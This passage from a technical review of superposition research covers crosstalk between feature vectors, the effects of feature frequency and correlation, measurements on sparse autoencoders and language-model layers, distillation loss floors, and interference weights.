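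Under strong superposition, the feature vectors formed two groups by length. The most frequent features had vectors longer than 1, and the overlaps between these vectors were small, with a mean square close to Welch's minimum. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that these vectors resemble an equiangular tight frame. There were about m²/2 of them, close to the maximum for such a frame, m(m + 1)/2. The rarer features had vectors shorter than 1 and larger overlaps, some of which hardly decreased as the layer became wider.

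Guo and colleagues found the opposite trend in fully representing networks, where more frequent features had shorter vectors. The weight decay may explain the difference, because pulling every vector towards length 1 keeps rare features that the network might otherwise shorten or drop. The two studies also differ in the number of active features and in how skewed the frequencies are, so a direct comparison would require changing only the weight decay.

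When frequencies are very skewed, the loss falls faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues tested values of α from 0 to 2 in networks with 1,000 features and found that the exponent roughly followed

γ ≈ max(1, 2(α − 1))

For α = 2, doubling the width therefore reduces the loss to about a quarter.

Their explanation treats frequent and rare features separately. The squared overlaps of the frequent features fall as 1/m, and so does their error. In the worst case, the overlaps of the rare features don't shrink, so their error is proportional to the total firing probability of the features beyond the first m²/2. That total falls as m^(−2(α−1)).

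However, if both estimates held, the error that falls more slowly would dominate in wide layers, but the measured exponent matches the one that falls faster. For α below 1.5, the error of rare features must be lower than the worst case. Above 1.5, the error of frequent features must either fall faster than 1/m or be too small to matter at the widths tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that training prioritizes the most frequent features as the frequencies become more skewed, but they describe the rule as an observation and can't predict where the change occurs. When they used 50 to 150 dimensions, so that m²/2 exceeded the number of features, γ stayed near 1 up to α = 1.5 and then rose more slowly than the rule predicts.

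For α = 1, Liu and colleagues also varied the average number of active features from 1 to about 7.5 and found that the loss was roughly proportional to it, whereas the many-feature theory predicts a nearly quadratic increase above the critical width. But the theory assumes many active features, all of them rare, and at the upper end of this range the most frequent feature is active in every input. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether crosstalk predicts how the loss changes with both the width and the feature statistics, which would be a stronger test than matching an exponent.

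### What correlation breaks

When features are correlated, the loss is still a sum of one error per output, but reducing each error to three numbers can fail in several ways.

The symmetric argument assumes that a feature's value xᵢ and its crosstalk νᵢ are independent, so the crosstalk distribution is the same for active and inactive features. If feature j tends to fire with feature i, a positive Wᵢⱼ raises the output mostly when feature i is active, which may help, while a negative Wᵢⱼ lowers it in those cases, which may hurt.

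The variance of the crosstalk also changes. With correlated features it is

Var(νᵢ) = (1/aᵢ²) Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

where j and k run over all features except i. For independent features, only the terms with j = k remain, so the sum of squared entries is enough. Otherwise, the signs of the entries and their positions in the row matter too. The crosstalk may not even be Gaussian, because a group of features that fire together acts like one large term in the sum.

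Two features sharing one dimension show how much this can matter. Suppose p = 0.05, and compare independent features with features that always fire together with the same value:

| Vectors | Loss per feature, independent | Loss per feature, always together |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.0080 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 0.0004 | 0.0160 |

When the two values are equal, a layer with identical vectors stores their sum, and half of that sum is exactly right. If the vectors are antipodal, the layer stores the difference between the values, which is zero. The squared entries of W are the same in both arrangements, but correlation reverses which arrangement is better.

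Some correlations preserve the symmetry between features. Guo and colleagues created correlations of this kind by varying only the spread in the number of active features. Every row of W can still have the same statistics, but crosstalk is no longer independent of feature values. With a mean of 20 active features and a variance of 200, the highest they tested, an input in which a given feature is active has 29 other active features on average. Active features therefore receive about 45 percent more crosstalk variance than they would with 20 other active features. Averaging the loss over the number of active features, as Guo and colleagues do, accounts for this.

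Cowsik and colleagues propose studying data whose correlations form a sparse graph, in which each feature depends directly on only a few others. They expect that the loss might still be simple enough to calculate, but leave this to future work. One could try treating the crosstalk from a feature's neighbours in the graph separately. If the remaining dependence is weak enough, the rest of the crosstalk would still be close to Gaussian, and the error of feature i would depend on the usual three numbers and the few entries of W that connect it to its neighbours. This wouldn't work for features that depend on a common cause, such as the topic of a text, because each of them is correlated with many others.

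### Crosstalk that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks on data with such broad correlations. They began with 12 features arranged in a circle, with neighbouring features more strongly correlated than distant ones. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network learned much the same weights as a linear network, and the vectors formed a circle in the same order as the features. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged the vectors in antipodal pairs. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

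A linear network explains why overlap can help. Its best W is a projection onto the directions in which the data vary most. If the data vary in at most m directions, the network reproduces every input exactly. Measuring each value relative to its mean, the output before division by the gain is

aᵢxᵢ + crosstalk = xᵢ

so the crosstalk equals (1 − aᵢ)xᵢ. Other features supply exactly the part of the value that the feature's own gain leaves out. In the symmetric solution for independent features, the crosstalk is unrelated to xᵢ, and the gain has to be close to 1 or above it.

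Such a solution also needs smaller weights. If the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, the squared weights of the projection sum to m, whereas those of n unit vectors sum to n. Weight decay therefore favours using the correlations, especially in narrow layers.

Prieto and colleagues then used real text. Each of their 10,000 features was a common word, equal to 1 if the word appeared in a passage from Wikipedia and 0 otherwise. In a network with 200 dimensions, the vectors of words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when they added weight decay. The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in the correlations between words in the text.

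Crosstalk can carry most of the information about a feature, as it did for the word "Beatles". The network hardly reproduced the word when no other word was active, but in real passages it explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. They could also produce a false positive when "Beatles" was absent, but the ReLU and negative bias suppressed many of these errors, so the network both used crosstalk and suppressed it for the same feature.

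Frequency and correlation also interact. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that standard, and more than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. As the layer became wider, the vectors for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

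A class-wise theory based only on frequency would miss these patterns, since two equally common words can relate quite differently to the rest of the vocabulary. Prieto and colleagues have no general formula for when a network will use correlations and when it will filter out the crosstalk. Their networks also used the encoder's transpose as the decoder, and they leave separate decoders to future work.

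## Measurements on language models

The features of a language model are unknown, so tests of the theory on real models use substitutes, such as the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders, the neurons of a layer, or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). If a model resembled the symmetric solution, its features would have equal leverage and as little crosstalk as the width allows.

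### Crosstalk in released matrices

Borobia and colleagues tested this on 40 matrices that other groups had released. Twenty-four are decoders of sparse autoencoders, whose columns are dictionary directions. The other 16 come from the layers of LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. Their columns are the directions in which single neurons write their output. The 40 matrices cover five model families, with widths from 576 to 4,096 and from 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension.

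They scaled every column to length 1 and used the leverages to calculate the least average crosstalk that a linear decoder can achieve with each matrix. They then divided this by the lowest value possible for a matrix of the same shape, which gives a ratio that is 1 only if all leverages are equal. The calculation takes seconds and requires neither text nor the language model. They used seven random matrices with matching shapes as a baseline.

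| Matrices | Crosstalk relative to the minimum | Spread of leverage (standard deviation / mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Autoencoders for a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |
| 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |

Each released matrix has modestly more crosstalk than a random matrix of the same shape. The ratio of the two is largest for the autoencoder for layer 17 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Equal leverages would give the same average crosstalk as this autoencoder if the layer had about 3,400 dimensions instead of 4,096.

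The ratio depends more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, it falls from 1.20 in layer 17 to 1.02 in the last layer. In three autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-160M, with 5, 43 and 85 directions per dimension, it stays between 1.067 and 1.075, even though the spread of leverage rises from 0.28 to 0.47. The ratio hardly changes because it depends mostly on the features with the smallest leverage, while a few features with unusually large leverage can account for much of the spread.

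Random vectors come closer to the minimum than any of the 40 released matrices, although researchers have taken a ratio close to 1 as a sign that training finds an efficient arrangement.

### Where the extra crosstalk comes from

The uneven leverage might be a by-product of fitting a sparse autoencoder. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of autoencoders released by the research group EleutherAI. One set covers ten layers of the language model SmolLM2-135M, and the other covers the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. EleutherAI trained both sets with the same data and recipe.

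Across all ten layers, the autoencoders for the trained model have ratios of at least 1.0105, while those for the random copy have ratios of at most 1.0065. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned. This is convincing for most of the excess, but fitting the autoencoders evidently contributes a little, because those for the random copy are still less even than random matrices. In the trained layer with the smallest excess, 1.05 percent, between a third and two thirds of it could come from fitting. In the deepest layer tested, where the excess is 3.2 percent, at most a fifth could come from fitting.

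This comparison covers one small model and doesn't include the 16 matrices of neuron directions. It also doesn't identify which learned property makes the leverages uneven. Differences in feature frequency don't necessarily make them uneven, because vectors in random directions already divide the dimensions almost optimally among independent features with different frequencies. Correlation between features is a more likely cause. If related features crowd into a few dimensions, as related words did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, each has low leverage.

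This crowding needn't be harmful. The ratio weights every squared overlap equally, however often the two features fire together, so it measures crosstalk for independent, equally frequent features. The actual crosstalk in a language model could be higher or lower.

Dictionary entries that never fire cause a similar problem. They add no crosstalk when the model runs, but they change the leverage of all the other entries, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different ratios. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge this and say correcting it would require activation data.

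*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) counts features from activation data. It computes each dictionary entry's share of the total activation and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares. With n equally active entries the result is n, and entries that never fire add nothing. If half of 100,000 features had 19 times the activation of the other half, the count would be about 61,000. In the language model Pythia-70M, the count per neuron was highest in early layers and then declined. The method handles unequal use well, but it ignores the directions of the entries, so it can't measure crosstalk.

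Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many active on–off features are enough to guarantee that at least one feature is undetectable, meaning that no linear rule with a threshold gives the right answer for that feature on every input. The number was between 13 and 45 for the released matrices, 4 to 40 lower than for random matrices of the same shapes.

This is a worst case, like the theory's guarantees for every input. With equal leverage and many features per dimension, the number is about √m, or 64 for a width of 4,096. With as many active entries as people use in practice, the test rules out nearly every feature even in the random matrices, so little can be learned from it about typical inputs. Borobia and colleagues didn't compare either measure with reconstruction quality or with how well researchers can steer a model, so the practical harm from uneven leverage is unknown.

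### Squared error and fourth-power error

Released models can't show how the choice of training loss affects leverage, so Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on a task related to the superposition model. In this task, a layer of m neurons has to compute a simple function of each of 2m or 4m features. Some networks minimised the squared error, and others minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily. The table gives the crosstalk ratio for 2m features.

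| Width m | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.003 |

Under squared error, some features had much shorter vectors than others and therefore very little leverage. A ratio of 18.6 would result, for example, if half the features had almost a dimension each and the others had a leverage of 0.026. Shi and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which networks trained with squared error computed half the features and dropped the rest. Higher powers gave all features nearly the same error.

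This resembles partial representation in narrow layers, where dropping features also lowers the average squared error. But the networks here had to compute something new in the narrow layer, and when networks only have to reproduce their inputs, their features readily share dimensions under squared error. The experiment shows that the loss can determine whether features share dimensions evenly, but the result may not carry over to language models, which train on neither of these losses.

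Every column of the released matrices is scaled to length 1, which hides any differences in length. The ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018 therefore don't rule out partial representation in the language models.

With 400 neurons and the fourth-power loss, a linear rule could detect every feature when up to 10 were active. The limit was 8 for random vectors and 1 for squared error. The relative advantage over random vectors shrank with width, from 42 percent at 50 neurons to 18 percent at 400. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have been further from their best solution.

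Even the training loss isn't always lowest when crosstalk is lowest. When Borobia and colleagues froze a random encoder and trained only the decoder, the trained decoder had nearly twice the crosstalk of the best linear decoder but less than a quarter of the training loss.

### Token vectors and the width of the model

Liu and colleagues used tokens as features. A language model's output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token by comparing its final internal state with all these vectors. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the layer has at most a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors must overlap.

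The measurements covered the OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All the token vectors had appreciable length, so the output layers represent every token. After the vectors were scaled to length 1, their mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so this result doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way.

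Token frequencies were much less equal than the feature frequencies in the symmetric model. In samples of a million tokens from four collections of text, the frequency of the i-th most common token was roughly proportional to 1/i. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the loss was still close to inversely proportional to m when feature frequencies followed this distribution, provided the network represented every feature.

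Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. To connect this with overlaps, Liu and colleagues suppose that the final state points exactly along the vector wᵢ of the correct token i. Any overlap with another token's vector changes that token's probability. For small overlaps, the part of the loss that depends on width is then about

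½ e^(−‖wᵢ‖) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ/‖wᵢ‖)²

The sum contains squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m if the vectors' lengths don't change with width. In the models they analysed, the average length depended little on width. They attribute the terms linear in the overlaps to tokens that can follow the same text, and assume these terms don't depend on width.

They then measured the losses of the models on four text collections and fitted

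loss = C/m^γ + constant

The loss was fitted with one exponent γ and one coefficient C for all models, plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, which makes 18 parameters, 16 of them constants. The constants are necessary because even a perfect model can't predict the next token with certainty. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on width. This is close to the predicted 50 percent, although the exponent is below the predicted value of 1 by more than twice the quoted error.

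The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because wider models are also larger in other ways. In the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the number of parameters grows with the width m as m^2.52. In an earlier fit, the loss of these models falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponent 0.35. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 for the width. Any theory that explains the exponent for parameters would therefore predict a width exponent near 0.9 in this family, whether or not it involves superposition.

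Depth complicates the fit, since the wider models generally have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss probably comes from representing tokens and part from processing text in the layers. They argue that model designers balance width and depth well enough to keep the two parts similar, which would leave the exponent close to 1. They don't know how the second part depends on depth, so the fit can't separate the two parts.

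Shi and colleagues object that the analysis treats tokens as features and measures only the output layer. The features inside a model, such as a topic or a grammatical role, could overlap quite differently. The measurements are consistent with superposition limiting the output layer, but they don't show what makes the whole network's loss fall.

The many-feature theory doesn't apply directly to tokens either, because only one token comes next and crosstalk isn't a sum of many terms. But the 1/m dependence doesn't require many terms.

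### A loss floor in narrow distilled models

A cleaner test would change the width and keep the number of layers fixed. Sarkar and Deka (2026) did this in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, using distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Students often stop improving at a loss above zero, and Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the student being too narrow for all of the teacher's features.

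They assume that a layer of width m can hold at most m/(p log(1/p)) features, and that the student keeps the most important ones. The floor is then the total importance of the features it drops. For n features, the width needed to keep them all is

pn log(1/p)

which is the same expression as the critical width of Guo and colleagues. But Sarkar and Deka count only the error from dropped features, which is zero at that width, whereas in the theory of Guo and colleagues half the error remains.

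The teacher model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Sparse autoencoders trained on three of its layers provided estimates of n and p. In layer 12, the autoencoder used 28,665 dictionary entries, with 218 active on average, which gives a critical width of 1,065.

This number depends heavily on the autoencoder. A penalty in its training controls how many entries are active, and halving the number of active entries would lower the critical width to about 610. For layer 8, the paper gives the average number of active entries as 235 in one place and about 7,400 in another, which correspond to critical widths of about 1,150 and 10,600.

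Sarkar and Deka trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher. The table gives their final losses in nats per token, the natural-logarithm unit of information. The last column is the predicted loss from dropped features, multiplied by a fitted factor of 9.

| Student width | Final loss | Excess over the widest student | Predicted from dropped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
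| 256 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

The predictions have the right order and roughly the right size for the narrowest students. But the widest student has the same architecture as its teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would give it a loss of zero. Its loss of 0.586 must come from incomplete training, not from a lack of width. Sarkar and Deka treat this amount as a fixed baseline for all widths, although narrower students could fall short of their own best loss by a different amount. Training the narrowest student for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000 lowered its loss by 2.8 percent, so it hadn't reached its lowest possible loss either.

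The paper's two fits give different predictions for wider students. The fit with a fixed baseline implies that the loss can't fall below about 0.59. In the second fit, the loss falls as m^(−0.47) towards 0.13, which predicts about 0.45 at a width of 2,048. This exponent is about half the 0.91 that Liu and colleagues found. The experiment doesn't support a 1/m law, but it doesn't refute their result either, because it used only five students and didn't train them fully.

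Sarkar and Deka also tested whether simple classifiers could still detect six properties of a text, such as whether it was in French or about sports, from the students' internal activations. Even at a width of 128, accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of the teacher's. They infer that the students lost thousands of finer features instead, but they didn't check any of those features individually.

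Their experiments on the toy superposition model give more direct support. The predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93, although these networks had at most 40 features. (The paper reports 93.9 percent as an average error in one place and describes the accuracy as above 93 percent in another.) The language-model experiment establishes that narrower students, which also have far fewer parameters, end with a higher loss after the same number of training steps, but it doesn't establish a geometric limit.

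### Which weights are worth reading

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that their solution could help researchers know when not to analyse individual weights. In the symmetric solution, the entry Wᵢⱼ that connects two different features arises by chance during training, so trying to explain why feature j slightly excites feature i would mean interpreting noise.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, examines the same problem in language models. Once researchers have found the features in two layers, they can multiply the weight matrices between those layers to get a weight for every pair of features. Some of these weights are part of what the model has learned to compute. Others, called interference weights, exist only because the features overlap.

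The note considers two ways to tell meaningful weights from interference. The first compares each weight with its ideal value, the value it would have in a larger model with a separate dimension for every feature. The difference is interference. The second sets a single weight to zero and measures the loss. If the loss rises, the weight is meaningful.

Both methods give a clear answer for the symmetric solution. The ideal W is the identity matrix, so all off-diagonal entries are interference. In the earlier example with 100,000 features and 10,000 dimensions, setting one diagonal entry to zero raises that feature's error almost thirtyfold. Removing a typical off-diagonal entry lowers one output's error by only about one part in 100,000, although together these entries matter a great deal.

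Another test is to train a second network from a different random start, as Olah and colleagues did with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The meaningful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens in a one-layer language model.

Meaningful weights were harder to separate from interference weights for a feature in the same language model that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. The two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so ignoring all small weights would have discarded some meaningful ones. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy network that had to compute a sparse pattern of connections of different strengths instead of copying its input.

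Unequal frequencies make the size of a weight even less informative. Feature j contributes to the crosstalk variance on another output i in proportion to pⱼWᵢⱼ². A weight of 0.1 from a feature that fires 10 percent of the time contributes as much as a weight of 1 from a feature that fires 0.1 percent of the time.

Correlations between features cause further errors. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two groups of 100 features that were never active at the same time. Weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. Such a weight can be harmless because the two features it connects are never active together, and the ReLU removes negative crosstalk on inactive features.

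The two definitions can also contradict each other. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, related words helped to reconstruct the word "Beatles". Removing the weights that allow this would raise the loss, so they are meaningful by the second definition. A model with a dimension for every word could copy "Beatles" directly and wouldn't need these weights, so they are interference by the first definition. Comparing two training runs may not resolve this, because correlations in the text would tend to produce similar overlaps in both.

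Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion pairs, far too many to test one at a time. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation in a toy network, including the size of a weight, how often it has an effect, and its average effect on the output. They judged each measure by whether the weights it selected accounted for most of the reduction in the loss, since missing an important weight is worse than missing a minor one. They found the results promising but described all the findings as preliminary and asked readers to place low confidence in them.

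Even a perfect method for finding interference weights wouldn't make it safe to ignore them for every purpose. Their effects are small on average because crosstalk from different features mostly cancels, but Shi and colleagues describe how an attacker can choose many small changes to an input so that their crosstalk on one output all has the same sign. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than meaningful ones for judging whether a model is safe, but they aren't fully convinced.
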